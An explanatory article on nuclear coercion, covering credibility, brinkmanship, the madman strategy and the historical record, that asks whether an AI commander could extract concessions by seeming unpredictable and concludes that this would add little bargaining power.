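# Strategic unpredictability and bargaining by autonomous AI in nuclear deterrence

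## Nuclear threats and what an AI in command would change

Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening to answer it with nuclear weapons. Since the 1950s, strategists have also asked whether a state can use these weapons to win concessions, and whether a leader wins more by seeming volatile or by letting a crisis slip partly out of control. A newer question is whether an artificial intelligence (AI) that controlled nuclear forces could win concessions by being deliberately unpredictable or by displaying aggression. No government has publicly given an AI the authority to launch nuclear weapons, so nobody has observed such bargaining. The evidence comes from theory, the record of human leaders, survey experiments and simulations.

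### Why a nuclear threat is hard to believe

Deterrence uses a threat to stop someone from doing something they have not yet done ("do not invade"). Compellence, a term from the economist Thomas Schelling, uses a threat to make someone do something or undo what they have done ("withdraw"). Both need credibility, which is how likely the target thinks the threatener is to carry out the threat. Both also need assurance, a promise not to punish the target if it complies, because a target that expects punishment either way has no reason to comply.

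The obvious problem with nuclear threats is credibility. The major nuclear powers have a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. Suppose state A threatens a nuclear attack on state B unless B hands over a province. If B refuses and A attacks, B's surviving submarines and missiles will destroy A. A is therefore better off accepting a refusal than carrying out the threat. B can predict this, so it refuses.

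Theorists usually model the standoff as the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other, the one who swerves loses face, and both die if neither swerves. In the table below, each state either concedes or stands firm. Each cell lists illustrative payoffs, first A's and then B's.

| | B concedes | B stands firm |
|---|---|---|
| **A concedes** | 0, 0 | −1, +1 |
| **A stands firm** | +1, −1 | −100, −100 |

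A should stand firm if it is sure that B will concede, and concede if it is sure that B will stand firm. The same holds for B, so the payoffs in the table don't determine which side concedes. If A puts the chance of B standing firm at *p*, standing firm gives A an average payoff of (1 − *p*) − 100*p*, and conceding gives −*p*, so A should stand firm only while *p* is below 1 in 100. A small suspicion that the other side will stand firm is therefore enough to make a state concede. This is why resolve, the amount of risk a side will accept rather than concede, matters so much in these crises, and why each side has a motive to exaggerate its own.

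The same payoffs show what a threat has to achieve. After A makes its demand, B estimates the chance *r* that refusing ends in disaster and the chance *s* that disaster comes even if B complies. If B refuses and no disaster follows, A has backed down and B gets +1.

- Refusing is worth (1 − *r*) − 100*r*, or 1 − 101*r*.
- Complying is worth −(1 − *s*) − 100*s*, or −1 − 99*s*.
- B therefore complies only if 101*r* > 2 + 99*s*.

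With perfect assurance (*s* = 0), a risk of about 2 percent is enough to make B concede. But if the risk is the same whether B concedes or refuses (*r* = *s*), the condition reduces to *r* > 1, which is impossible, so no level of risk would make B concede. An AI that was as likely to fire after a concession as after a refusal would therefore have no bargaining power, however much everyone feared it.

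### Whether nuclear threats win concessions

The historical record is less encouraging for would-be nuclear coercers than a bar as low as two percent might suggest, and political scientists disagree sharply about how to interpret that record.

The sceptical case starts with Sechser and Fuhrmann (2017), who analysed 210 compellent threats from 1918 to 2001 in *Standoffs*, a chapter of their book *Nuclear Weapons and Coercive Diplomacy*. In each case, at least one state demanded a change in the status quo and threatened force. They counted a threat as successful only if the target met every demand and the challenger used no force. Challengers with nuclear weapons succeeded 20 percent of the time, and those without them 32 percent. When only the challenger had nuclear weapons, the rate was 16 percent, against 33 percent in all other cases. After controlling for conventional power, stakes and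 other factors, they found no statistically significant gap between nuclear and non-nuclear challengers, so the study found that nuclear weapons did not help challengers, but not that they hurt them.

The failures include some where the target had little to lose by giving way, such as the American demand in 1979 that Iran release the embassy hostages. Perkovich (2017), in *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats*, a review of the book, noted that nuclear-armed states account for only ten of the successes, and that three of these are one event, Serbia's withdrawal of heavy artillery from Sarajevo, which the dataset lists separately for the United States, Britain and France. In a separate test in the book, covering 348 territorial disputes, nuclear states won concessions in 35 percent and other states in 36 percent.

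Sechser and Fuhrmann argue that nuclear threats tend to lack credibility when used for coercion, because a strike would usually ruin the disputed territory or fail to free the hostages the coercer wants released. It would also bring sanctions and isolation, and prompt other states to rush to arm themselves. A coercer is also demanding something it has so far lived without, so its survival is rarely at stake. Sechser and Fuhrmann accept that nuclear threats can be credible when a state is defending itself against conquest.

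They also considered brinkmanship, the standard answer to the credibility problem, in which one side raises a shared risk of nuclear war that neither side fully controls so that the other will concede. They doubted that leaders would do this, because leaders prefer to keep control. Their data fit that doubt but do not prove it. Nuclear challengers made shows of force in about 78 percent of cases and non-nuclear challengers in 74 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Handing the launch decision to an AI would be a loss of control on a scale that leaders have mostly avoided.

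Matthew Kroenig reached the opposite conclusion from different data. In *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (2013), he argued that a state with a larger arsenal expects to lose less in a nuclear war and can therefore run more risk, even when both sides can launch a second strike. In the chicken table, the two sides' payoffs in the bottom right cell would then differ. If A lost 50 in a disaster instead of 100, it could stand firm when the chance of B also standing firm was as high as 2 percent, instead of 1 percent. Kroenig tested the idea on 52 pairings of nuclear-armed opponents in 20 crises and found that the state with more weapons was more likely to win. In his 2018 book, the chapter *The Correlates of Nuclear Crisis Outcomes* reports that superior states were "over ten times more likely" than inferior ones to achieve their basic goals.

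Sechser and Fuhrmann replied that the superior side won only 10 of the 20 crises, which they likened to a coin flip. That seems unfair to Kroenig, because superior states did do better than their opponents. By Sechser and Fuhrmann's own table, the side with fewer weapons won only two crises (the Berlin Wall crisis of 1961 and the war in Angola in 1975), and the other eight had no winner. Their other objection is stronger. Many of the superior side's victories are successes of deterrence, such as the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995–96, which Kroenig counts as an American win although the United States was protecting the status quo. At least one, the 1964 Congo crisis, is counted as an American victory over the Soviet Union even though, as Sechser and Fuhrmann point out, Washington made no threat against Moscow, so there was no threat to test.

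The evidence on the other side has problems too. Kroenig (2013), writing on the blog *Duck of Minerva*, objected that almost nothing in the compellent-threats dataset predicts success, not even conventional power or the stakes. He added that the statistically significant results mostly favour weaker states, which he took as a sign of bad coding. H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable XI-15*, a set of scholarly reviews of the 2017 book, raised the concern that ambitious states and states in dangerous neighbourhoods are more likely to build nuclear weapons, which could distort any comparison with states that did not build them.

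Kroenig's sample is also small enough that his results depend a good deal on the choice of statistical model. Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev reanalysed his data in *Survivability Not Superiority* and found that an arsenal's ability to survive an attack mattered more than its size, but they warned against drawing strong conclusions from so few cases. Charles Glaser, a specialist in nuclear strategy, argued in an H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable on Kroenig's book that Kroenig had not overturned the older case against superiority when each side can destroy the other. The Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (2026) continued the dispute, calling the theory behind superiority incoherent and the policies built on it dangerous.

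Downes and Glaser (2024), in the draft paper *Compelling with the Bomb*, criticized both camps' statistics for measuring the effect of *owning* nuclear weapons, even though nobody made a nuclear threat in most of the cases. They looked for demands backed by an explicit or tacit threat to use a nuclear weapon and found only ten, in nine cases, since 1945. About 30 percent worked. The plausible successes are the American threat against Japan in 1945, the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and the second of two Soviet threats against China in 1969. With only ten demands, reclassifying one outcome would change the success rate by ten percentage points, so the exact figure is unreliable.

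Their explanation depends on which states remain in a crisis. States that expect to lose tend to concede early or never enter, so those that remain when a nuclear threat arrives are well matched and determined, and nobody can predict the outcome from the size of the arsenals. Surprise threats are the exception, because a target that had not expected a nuclear threat must suddenly take it into account and may concede if the balance is badly against it. The published version, *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats* (Downes and Glaser 2026), keeps this distinction between expected and unexpected threats.

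On balance, the evidence suggests that owning nuclear weapons gives a state no general advantage in extracting concessions, as sceptics argue, though it does not show that explicit nuclear threats never work. An AI negotiator would start from that low base rate of success. A state that announced its AI commander in advance also could not count on surprise, because its opponents would take the AI into account before deciding whether to enter a crisis.

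### Four degrees of AI involvement

"AI in command" can mean arrangements that differ greatly in how much they let a machine do:

- **Analysis and warning.** Software sorts satellite and radar data, flags possible launches or tracks an opponent's forces. People interpret the output and decide.
- **Advice.** The system proposes options to the leader or estimates how an opponent would respond to each. The leader may still ignore it, at least formally.
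- **Automatic launch under fixed conditions.** Designers write down in advance what must be true before weapons fly, and the system launches when its sensors report that those conditions hold. It has no say over what the conditions are.
- **Open-ended bargaining.** The system has discretion to make threats, judge the replies, offer terms and strike.

Only the last of these is an AI that bargains in the full sense. Judging by the public record from the first half of 2026, no state is close to having one.

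States have mostly automated analysis and warning. Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems include the sensors that detect attacks and the links that carry launch orders. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) points out that many parts of the nuclear infrastructure have been automatic since the 1960s, but this older automation did not use machine learning, in which software learns patterns from data. He finds only "nascent evidence, at best" on how militaries will bring newer AI into their nuclear systems. One use he discusses is recognising missile launches faster. Developers would have to train such a system on simulated attacks, because there is no large record of real ones.

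The US military appears to be adopting AI more slowly for nuclear operations than for other work. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, two analysts of military AI, told War on the Rocks (2026) that nuclear operations are "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis and office work, though some nuclear work continues, such as cybersecurity for NC3. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* describes Rhombus, a firm with a $200 million US Air Force contract for AI decision support, and argues that software that predicts launches could encourage strikes on missiles before they are fired. This is the magazine's inference, and the contract does not show that anyone has connected such software to nuclear decisions.

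Officials who worked on US policy accept AI in nuclear systems but not in the decision to use the weapons. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, Chris McGuire, formerly a nuclear arms control expert at the State Department, said that AI has to run throughout nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) because of its value for warning and detection, but that the decision to fire must stay with the president. The United States and China, among others, have publicly pledged to maintain human control. The Soviet Perimeter system, the closest known approach to automatic launch, predates modern AI, and its exact workings remain in dispute. All of this calls for some caution because states keep the details of military AI secret, as Pranay Vaddi, a former White House arms control official, said in the same conversation.

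### Three devices behind the word "unpredictable"

Advice to be unpredictable in a nuclear crisis conflates three ways of making a target afraid to refuse. All three aim to raise *r*, the chance of disaster if the target refuses, but they differ in how they do this and in how they affect *s*, the chance of disaster if it complies.

In brinkmanship, a state puts its forces on alert or moves missiles forward, which makes accidents and misjudgments more likely. The target doesn't have to believe that the leader would choose nuclear war, only that events might lead to one and that conceding would reduce the danger. Leaders dislike brinkmanship partly because it exposes their own state to the same risk.

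The madman strategy targets beliefs about the threatener. A leader tries to appear irrational or volatile so that the target stops assuming he sees the −100 outcome as that bad. If he is only pretending, the real danger need not rise much. But a leader who seems mad enough to start a nuclear war may also seem mad enough to start one after getting what he asked for. In the example above, if the target puts that chance at 5 percent, the risk from refusing has to reach about 7 percent, instead of 2, before conceding makes sense.

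A commitment device removes or penalises the threatener's own option to back down. In the game of chicken, a driver can commit by throwing the steering wheel out of the window where the other driver can see it. An automatic launch system could also serve as a commitment device if the opponent knew its launch conditions and trusted it to fire if they occurred and hold fire if they did not. Such a device works by being predictable, so any randomness in it would weaken the threat, the assurance, or both.

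The most capable AI commander is not necessarily the one most committed to carrying out its threats. A system with discretion to bargain also has discretion to back down, and an opponent who expects it to weigh the costs of nuclear war sensibly has the same reason to refuse as before. Its owner could try to give it strange preferences or a policy of acting partly at random. For either to strengthen the threat, it would have to raise the opponent's fear of refusing much more than the fear of complying, and the opponent would have to be able to tell the difference between the two risks.

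## Threats that leave the outcome partly to chance

Brinkmanship avoids the credibility problem because a leader who would never choose nuclear war over a province might still take a step that carries a 1 percent risk of nuclear war. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980; first published in 1960) is the classic statement of this idea. Schelling developed it in *Arms and Influence* (1966), where he described nuclear crises as a "competition in risk taking".

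### Why the risk has to be partly outside the leader's control

A vague threat is usually a weak one. A leader who says "we may retaliate" admits that the decision is still his, so the opponent only has to predict what he will prefer when the time comes, and he will prefer to survive. If the opponent goes ahead and he does not retaliate, it learns that he holds back when he has the choice.

Schelling thought a threat that leaves the outcome partly to chance could work if even the leader making it didn't know what would happen. The threat then amounts to "I may or may not, and even I can't be altogether sure." The uncertainty has to come from something neither side fully controls, such as a false alarm, a panicking officer or a misreading of the other side's moves.

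To create this risk, a government has to do something that makes the situation harder to control. An announcement alone isn't enough. Schelling's example is a driver whose hitchhiker pulls a gun. The driver floors the accelerator and says he will kill them both unless the hitchhiker throws the gun out of the window. The hitchhiker has reason to believe him because they are already in danger. The tactic also depends on the danger rising gradually with speed. If the car were safe below sixty and certain to crash at sixty, the driver would never reach sixty, and the hitchhiker would know it.

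Limited war can create risk in the same way. Even a small force with no hope of winning can create it, because fighting between nuclear powers can grow in ways that neither side foresees. Schelling compared the Western forces in Europe to a series of tripwires, each attached to a chance mechanism, with the odds of general war rising as an attacker crossed one after another. He also believed that the American landing in Lebanon in 1958 succeeded because it was risky, but a single case isn't enough to separate the effect of the risk from the effect of the troops.

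Schelling's purest example is an imaginary black box containing a roulette wheel. Its owner starts it and shows the Soviets that the wheel will spin once a day, with a known probability of setting off total war each time. The box runs until they meet his demands, and he cannot stop it himself. Schelling thought this kind of threat especially suited to compellence. A leader who wants to deter can wait for the opponent to make the first move, but one who wants to compel has to start something himself. No leader would start something certain to end in disaster for his own side too, but he might start something with a 1 percent risk of disaster each week. A target that held out for ten weeks would then face a total risk of about 9.6 percent.

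### What the risk costs the challenger

Suppose a challenger demands a concession that would leave the target 10 worse off, and each side would lose 1,000 in a nuclear disaster. If the target refuses and no disaster follows, neither side gains or loses anything. If refusing carries a risk *r* of disaster, the target loses 1,000*r* on average by refusing and 10 by conceding, so it concedes when the risk exceeds 1 percent.

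The challenger gains 10 if the target concedes, which happens with probability *q*. It runs the risk only if the target refuses, so its average payoff is 10*q* − 1,000*r*(1 − *q*). With a 2 percent risk, this is 30*q* − 20, which is positive only if the chance of concession is above two thirds. The table repeats the calculation for other levels of risk. The last column covers twenty separate crises in which the target stands firm and the challenger runs the risk every time.

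| Risk after a refusal | Chance of concession needed to break even | Chance of at least one disaster in twenty refusals |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1% | 52% | 20% |
| 2% | 67% | 33% |
| 5% | 83% | 64% |
| 10% | 91% | 88% |
| 100% | 99% | 100% |

Every risk in the table is high enough to make this target concede if it has the payoffs above and understands the threat. Schelling concluded that the challenger should choose the smallest risk that works. In his notation, the minimum is 1/(1 + *X*), where *X* is the target's additional loss if disaster occurs instead of concession, divided by its loss from conceding. Here the target loses 10 by conceding and 990 more in a disaster, so *X* is 99 and the minimum is 1 percent.

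The chance of concession still matters because even a large enough threat can fail. Schelling noted that the challenger may have misjudged what the target wants, the message may not get through, or the target may already have committed itself. In this example, a challenger that thinks refusal at least as likely as concession has no threat worth making, whatever the level of risk. Schelling assumed that the chance of failure doesn't depend on the size of the threat, which he admitted was a special case. If some targets fear disaster less than others, a larger risk would persuade more of them to concede, and the best threat could be well above the minimum.

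The threat is also worse for the challenger if the accident can happen before the target has had time to answer, as when the driver crashes while the hitchhiker is still thinking. Suppose half of the 2 percent risk comes in that interval. Even if the target is certain to concede, the challenger has a 99 percent chance of gaining 10 and a 1 percent chance of losing 1,000, which is slightly worse than making no demand.

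A challenger that breaks even at a 2 percent risk of disaster per refusal might win forty concessions in sixty crises, worth 400 in total. Its expected loss from the twenty refusals would also be 400, but it would lose nothing unless a disaster occurred. There would be about a 67 percent chance of no disaster and a 33 percent chance of at least one, and the first would probably end the series.

The challenger couldn't learn much from a run of good luck. Schelling compared it to surviving a round of Russian roulette, which doesn't show that the game is safe. Suppose an official starts out thinking it equally likely that every crisis carries a 2 percent risk of disaster and that none carries any risk. After twenty crises without a disaster, he should still put the probability that the 2 percent figure is right at about 40 percent.

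### Brinkmanship as a contest of resolve

The example leaves out what happens after the target refuses. If the challenger then takes a single 2 percent risk, it gains nothing, so it would rather not take it. Going ahead makes sense only if the target might still give in.

In *Nuclear Deterrence Theory* (1990), the political scientist Robert Powell modelled brinkmanship as a continuing contest. The risk of disaster rises as the crisis goes on, and each side must decide whether to stay in or give way. In the example above, the target's resolve, meaning the highest risk it would accept before conceding, is 1 percent. The challenger would accept a risk *r* as long as 10(1 − *r*) is more than 1,000*r*, so its resolve is just under 1 percent, very slightly lower than the target's.

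If the prize were worth 30 to the challenger, it would accept a risk of up to 2.9 percent. If both sides knew both figures, the target would see that it would quit first, so it would concede immediately and nobody would run any risk. In the original version, the challenger would quit first, so it would have no reason to make the demand. A prolonged contest therefore requires some uncertainty about the other side's resolve.

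This also shows why a commitment is more useful than a willingness to take risks. The challenger that gains 10 can benefit from a 2 percent threat if the target believes it will carry it out, but it would not choose to run that risk after the target refused.

The standard models of brinkmanship give military strength almost no role. *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power* (Powell 2015) adds it by assuming that bringing more force to a crisis helps a challenger prevail in the fighting but makes nuclear escalation more likely. In this model, the challenger uses less force when the balance of resolve is more likely to favour the defender. When each increase in force raises the nuclear risk more steeply, conflict at high levels of violence becomes less likely and conflict at lower levels more likely, a pattern strategists call the stability-instability paradox.

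Schram (2025), in *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, reached a less reassuring conclusion by focusing on how long a war lasts. In his model a conventional war can turn nuclear by accident at any moment, at a rate *n*. It ends conventionally at a rate α/[*p*(1 − *p*)], where *p* is the defender's chance of winning and α sets how quickly wars end in general. Lopsided wars end quickly, so they leave less time for accidents. The chance that the war ends in a nuclear exchange is

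*n* ÷ (*n* + α/[*p*(1 − *p*)]).

With illustrative values of 0.01 for *n* and 0.25 for α, an evenly matched war has about a 1 percent chance of ending in a nuclear exchange. If the defender has a 90 percent chance of winning, the figure falls to about 0.36 percent.

Schram lists automated launch decisions among the things that raise *n*. His model suggests that an opponent facing this extra danger may commit more force to finish the war quickly, rather than give way as the automating state might hope. He interprets the Soviet suppression of the Hungarian uprising in 1956 and Indian actions in Kashmir in 2019 this way. Extra nuclear risk also makes war worse for the state defending the status quo, which may become less willing to fight and so less able to deter. These results come from a model and are illustrated with cases that fit it. Schram notes that they could change if heavier or faster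 attacks made escalation more likely.

### Why this differs from bluffing at poker

Unpredictability also helps in poker, but for a different reason. Suppose the pot holds $100 and a player bets $100, sometimes with an unbeatable hand and sometimes with a worthless one. The opponent must pay $100 for a chance to win $200. If one in three of these bets is a bluff, calling breaks even on average, so the opponent can't exploit the player by calling or by folding. This works only as long as the opponent can't tell which bets are bluffs.

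Poker between two players is zero-sum because whatever one loses, the other wins. Schelling pointed out that randomising in zero-sum games stops an opponent from anticipating a move. In games that mix conflict with common interests, however, a player often wants the opponent to anticipate him correctly. The owner of the black box wants the Soviets to know the odds exactly. Neither side knows whether the wheel will come up wrong on a given day, and both lose if it does.

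Randomising a nuclear threat can make an oversized threat smaller. Schelling imagined someone who has a grenade but would rather have tear gas. By threatening a small chance of setting off the grenade, he can reduce the threat to roughly the size he wants. Scaling down matters less for threats than for promises, because a promise has to be kept when it works, while a threat has to be carried out only when it fails. Scaling a threat down therefore reduces the expected harm if it fails.

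Concealment is still useful inside a conflict. Schelling's example is a state that makes the limits of a war clear to its enemy while randomising its air sorties within those limits. An AI that was good at hiding its next move could help with the sorties. In bargaining, though, the target has to understand what refusing would risk. An AI that hid whether it would launch after a refusal would only be repeating the vague threat "we may retaliate".

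### What a machine could add

No leader can set the risk of a crisis at exactly 1.1 percent. Schelling pictured the brink as an irregular slope where neither the person standing on it nor onlookers can tell how likely he is to slip. A machine could set the risk by drawing a random number each day and launching if it fell within a chosen range. This control is appealing because, as the table shows, a challenger that aims for 1.1 percent but accidentally creates a 5 percent risk needs an 83 percent chance of concession to break even, instead of 52 percent.

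But the machine would control only its own random draw. The opponent would put its forces on alert, and false alarms and mistakes on both sides would add to the danger. If these added between 0 and 3 percentage points to the machine's precise 1.1 percent, the total risk could be anywhere from 1.1 to 4.1 percent. The opponent might also attack the machine or its missiles before the next draw.

A more basic problem is that the owner may be able to switch the machine off. Suppose the owner has promised a draw with a 2 percent risk and the target refuses. If the draw goes ahead, the owner loses 20 on average and gains nothing, unless the target might still change its mind. An owner who can cancel the draw will want to do so, and the target can work this out in advance. The exact probability in the software then matters very little, because the real decision is whether to leave the machine running.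 Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, argue that automation can make nuclear threats more credible because it reduces human control over launch. By the same reasoning, every override the owner keeps removes some of that credibility.

Removing the switch creates a difficulty that Schelling's black box example does not address. The box must run until the target complies, so it needs a signal that this has happened. If the owner sends the signal, he can stop the box at any time by sending it falsely, and the risk is again his choice. If the box relies on its own sensors, a faulty sensor could keep it running after the target had given in. That possibility would weaken the target's assurance that complying will end the risk, and the threat depends on that assurance. Two such boxes with incompatible demands would run until one of them went off.

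A programmed lottery would also be harder to defend politically than the risks Schelling had in mind. He observed that those risks are often a by-product of precautions a government would take anyway, so it never has to advertise its own fallibility or say that it finds the risk useful. A state that installed a random launcher could not explain the risk that way. For the threat to work, it would have to tell its opponent the odds, and its allies and citizens would probably hear them too.

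### Whether leaders gamble in this way

Sechser and Fuhrmann argue that leaders prefer to keep control, and they have called brinkmanship a myth. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 offers evidence both for and against their view. President Kennedy's naval quarantine raised the chance that ships would exchange fire, which looks like brinkmanship. Yet some of the most dangerous events happened without any leader's order. An American U-2 spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace, and the fighters sent up in response carried nuclear air-to-air missiles because standard alert procedures required it. Soviet forces shot down another U-2 over Cuba without Moscow's permission, and Kennedy chose not to retaliate, passing up an opportunity to keep the risk high.

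Powell had raised a related theoretical objection in 1985. If leaders decide on every step up to nuclear war, rational ones will always stop before the last, and nothing is left to chance. Pauly and McDermott answered this in *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (2022). They agree that accidents rarely take the decision away from leaders, since someone has to decide whether to respond even to an accidental nuclear explosion. But they argue that nobody can be sure how a frightened or humiliated person will decide. Anger makes people accept more risk, fear makes them accept less, and a leader who has just been attacked may want revenge more than survival. Subordinates and allies may also act without the leader's approval. On this account, chance remains even when leaders make the decisions, so an opponent can fear a leader who has kept full control of his weapons.

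This answers Powell's objection well, but it only partly answers Sechser and Fuhrmann. It explains why crises are dangerous even when leaders are cautious, but it doesn't show that leaders raise the danger on purpose or that they gain anything when they do. Pauly and McDermott rely on illustrative cases, many of them from conventional wars, and don't test whether riskier behaviour wins more concessions.

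Their best evidence of deliberate risk-taking is a letter Kennedy sent to NATO's supreme commander during the Berlin crisis of 1961. He wrote that the Soviets had to see NATO's readiness to fight at a lower level, so that they would realise how great the risk of nuclear escalation was. The options he discussed included a limited nuclear attack mainly to demonstrate will, and he acknowledged that the allies would only partly control what followed. So at least one president planned in Schelling's terms, although NATO never had to carry out the plan.

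Other leaders have accepted some loss of control for different reasons. Schwartz and Horowitz note that American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan delegated launch authority in various circumstances. Much of this delegation was secret at the time, and an opponent can't give way to a risk it doesn't know about. Recent work on conventional coercion suggests that states may do better by containing the danger. *Threading the Needle* (2025) argues that threats of limited conventional success can coerce a nuclear-armed opponent. One condition is that the challenger has a militarily effective option that keeps escalation within the level it wants.

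If Pauly and McDermott are right, replacing a leader with a machine could reduce the pressure on an opponent. Much of the chance in their account comes from human anger, panic and wounded pride, and a machine that reliably chose the least damaging option would have none of these. They make an exception for a doomsday machine built in advance, because it would leave no human decision to fear. An AI commander with discretion falls somewhere between these two machines. It would create a Schelling-style risk only if its owner couldn't overrule it in time and its opponent thought it might launch when launching made no sense.

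## Appearing irrational: the record of human leaders

Daniel Ellsberg, an American nuclear strategist, gave the first full account of the madman strategy in a 1959 lecture called "The Political Uses of Madness". He imagined a blackmailer who threatens another state with war unless it meets his demand. He argued that a blackmailer who is "convincingly mad" may get what he wants even if the war would ruin both sides.

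McManus (2019) points out in *Revisiting the Madman Theory* that Ellsberg had two kinds of madness in mind. An unpredictable blackmailer might do anything, so the target sees at least a 1 percent chance that he will start a war. A blackmailer with abnormal payoffs is consistent and even predictable, but he either doesn't mind war or sees anything short of total victory as worthless.

A threat is much stronger when the blackmailer has abnormal payoffs and prefers war to a refusal. Disaster is then nearly certain if the target refuses, and the blackmailer need not be dangerous if it complies. In the chicken example, a 1 percent chance of war is too small to make the target concede, which takes about 2 percent. Ellsberg thought unpredictability was most useful against targets that would tolerate only a very small risk of war.

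Schelling similarly argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* that many attributes of rationality are handicaps in some conflicts. His examples included mental patients who get their way because others believe their threats of self-harm. Strategists call this the rationality of irrationality, meaning that a sane person can have good reasons to seem less than sane. Ellsberg did not recommend this strategy to his own government, and he later told McManus that he had meant the lecture as a warning about how America's adversaries might behave.

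### Nixon's secret alert

Richard Nixon named the strategy the "madman theory." In 1968 he told his aide H. R. Haldeman that he wanted the North Vietnamese to believe he might do anything to end the war. His staff would let slip that he was obsessed with communism, that nobody could restrain him when he was angry, and that he had his hand on the nuclear button.

In October 1969, President Nixon secretly put part of the US nuclear force on alert. The operation ended with eighteen B-52 bombers carrying thermonuclear weapons on patrols for three days. According to Seitz and Talmadge (2020), in *The Predictable Hazards of Unpredictability*, Nixon hoped the alert would alarm the Soviet Union enough for it to push North Vietnam into negotiating.

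The plan required Soviet intelligence to notice the alert without the American public or US allies noticing, because they would have objected. The administration therefore chose forces that could act without drawing public attention, whether or not they had anything to do with an attack on Vietnam. Soviet officials said in later interviews that they had seen American forces changing their status in various parts of the world but had no idea why. Moscow didn't change its position on Vietnam, and Nixon gained no leverage over Hanoi. To carry out the order, Strategic Air Command relaxed some of its peacetime safety rules, and a nuclear-armed B-52 came close to an accident.

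The alert therefore created some of the real danger that brinkmanship depends on, but the Soviets didn't know what they were supposed to do to end it. A clearer message might have failed too. One Soviet official remarked that Nixon regularly used alerts and leaks to exaggerate his intentions.

Historians also disagree about the purpose of the alert. Nixon may have wanted to deter a Soviet nuclear attack on China. If so, the episode is a poor test of the madman strategy, though still a good example of how hard an unexplained signal is to interpret.

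### Why an outburst is hard to believe

The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had already tried something similar. In November 1958 he gave the Western powers six months to accept a new status for West Berlin or lose their access to it. His reputation for drunken threats and fits of temper worried some of his opponents. US Secretary of State John Foster Dulles had described him as emotional and capable of acting without calculating the consequences.

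The British government wanted to accommodate Khrushchev by recognising East Germany and negotiating new access rights. President Eisenhower believed that backing down would gravely damage America's position, and he accepted some risk of war. Khrushchev dropped his ultimatum in September 1959. McManus infers from the difference between the British and American responses that fear of an emotional reaction can sway a less resolved opponent but not a more resolved one.

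Nixon, then vice president, met Khrushchev in Moscow in July 1959 and concluded that his table-pounding was for show. Ten years later, Nixon tried the same approach on Khrushchev's successors.

Opponents discount such behaviour because sane leaders can copy it. Suppose a target thinks there is a 1 percent chance that a leader is mad and will start a nuclear war if it refuses his demand, and a 99 percent chance that he is sane and will not. He then flies into a rage. If every mad leader would do this and 20 percent of sane leaders would fake it, the target should raise its estimate that he is mad to about 4.8 percent, more than enough to make it concede in the chicken example. If all sane leaders would fake it, the estimate stays at 1 percent. In that example, the rage makes the target concede only if fewer than half of sane leaders would fake it.

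This helps to explain political scientist Seanon Wong's finding, cited by McManus, that anger influenced bargaining in the Berlin crisis when it came from usually calm leaders. It also fits an objection from Seitz and Talmadge, who argue that leaders acquire their reputations early, so an experienced politician like Nixon could not suddenly become known as a madman.

Expensive military signals are harder to fake than rages, but they can fail too. Khrushchev moved medium-range missiles to bases near Berlin during the first crisis, and American intelligence largely missed it. In 1961, while trying to intimidate President Kennedy, he ordered the largest nuclear test in history. Delays pushed the test back to late October, and by then he had walled off West Berlin and dropped the issue.

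Allies can also undermine a leader's attempt to appear irrational. After President Truman said in 1950 that he had not ruled out nuclear weapons in Korea, British Prime Minister Clement Attlee flew to Washington and obtained a promise that the United States would consult Britain before using them. Allies who don't know that a leader is bluffing have a reason to restrain him, but telling them risks a leak.

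### When the target believes the leader is mad

A leader who overcomes all these problems may still fail for lack of assurance. Seitz and Talmadge argue that a leader who makes extreme demands about everything can't assure the target that a concession will end the demands. The target expects another demand to follow, which it would have to face from a weaker position.

In the chicken example, suppose every concession has a 50 percent chance of bringing another demand of the same size, and the target gives in each time. Conceding now costs the target 2 on average instead of 1, so it concedes only if refusing carries a risk of more than about 3 percent. If the chance of another demand is 90 percent, conceding costs 10 on average and the risk has to exceed about 11 percent. A target that expects its opponent to grow stronger may also prefer to fight immediately.

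McManus agrees with this objection but thinks it applies only to some kinds of perceived madness. She separates leaders who seem to pursue extreme preferences rationally from those who seem not to weigh consequences at all. She then asks whether the madness seems situational (limited to particular issues or provocations) or dispositional (part of how the leader approaches everything). The table gives her predictions and the case she used to illustrate each.

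| How the leader seems to opponents | Case | Predicted effect on bargaining |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme preferences on one issue | Hitler in the Sudetenland crisis, 1938 | Helpful |
| Irrational when provoked | Khrushchev over Berlin, 1958–59 | Potentially helpful |
| Extreme preferences on everything | Saddam Hussein against the George W. Bush administration | Harmful |
| Irrational at any time | Muammar Qaddafi against the Reagan administration | Harmful |

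McManus's clearest example of success is the Sudetenland crisis. Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, called Hitler "half mad" but reported no signs of insanity after meeting him. He was certain that refusing Hitler the Sudetenland, a part of Czechoslovakia where ethnic Germans lived, would mean war. Hitler also told him that it was his last territorial ambition in Europe, and Chamberlain repeatedly assured colleagues that Hitler wanted only to unite the German people. McManus accepts that Chamberlain may have exaggerated his confidence, but even that would suggest the promise mattered to his colleagues. Britain and France conceded the territory. After Hitler broke his false promise by occupying the Czech lands in March 1939, they went to war over his next target, Poland.

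A leader can't fully control which kind of madness his opponents see. British intelligence considered Saddam Hussein rational, but also fond of risk and determined to expand his power. The Clinton administration thought that pressure could contain him, while officials in the Bush administration concluded that a conflict with him was likely sooner or later and that they should not let him choose the moment. His decision to readmit weapons inspectors in late 2002 didn't prevent the invasion of Iraq.

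American officials believed that Qaddafi might lash out without provocation. After the bombing of a Berlin disco in 1986, the United States carried out airstrikes on Libya, and one target was a compound that contained his home. McManus thinks Washington probably hoped to kill him, as one would expect of a government that saw no point in bargaining with him.

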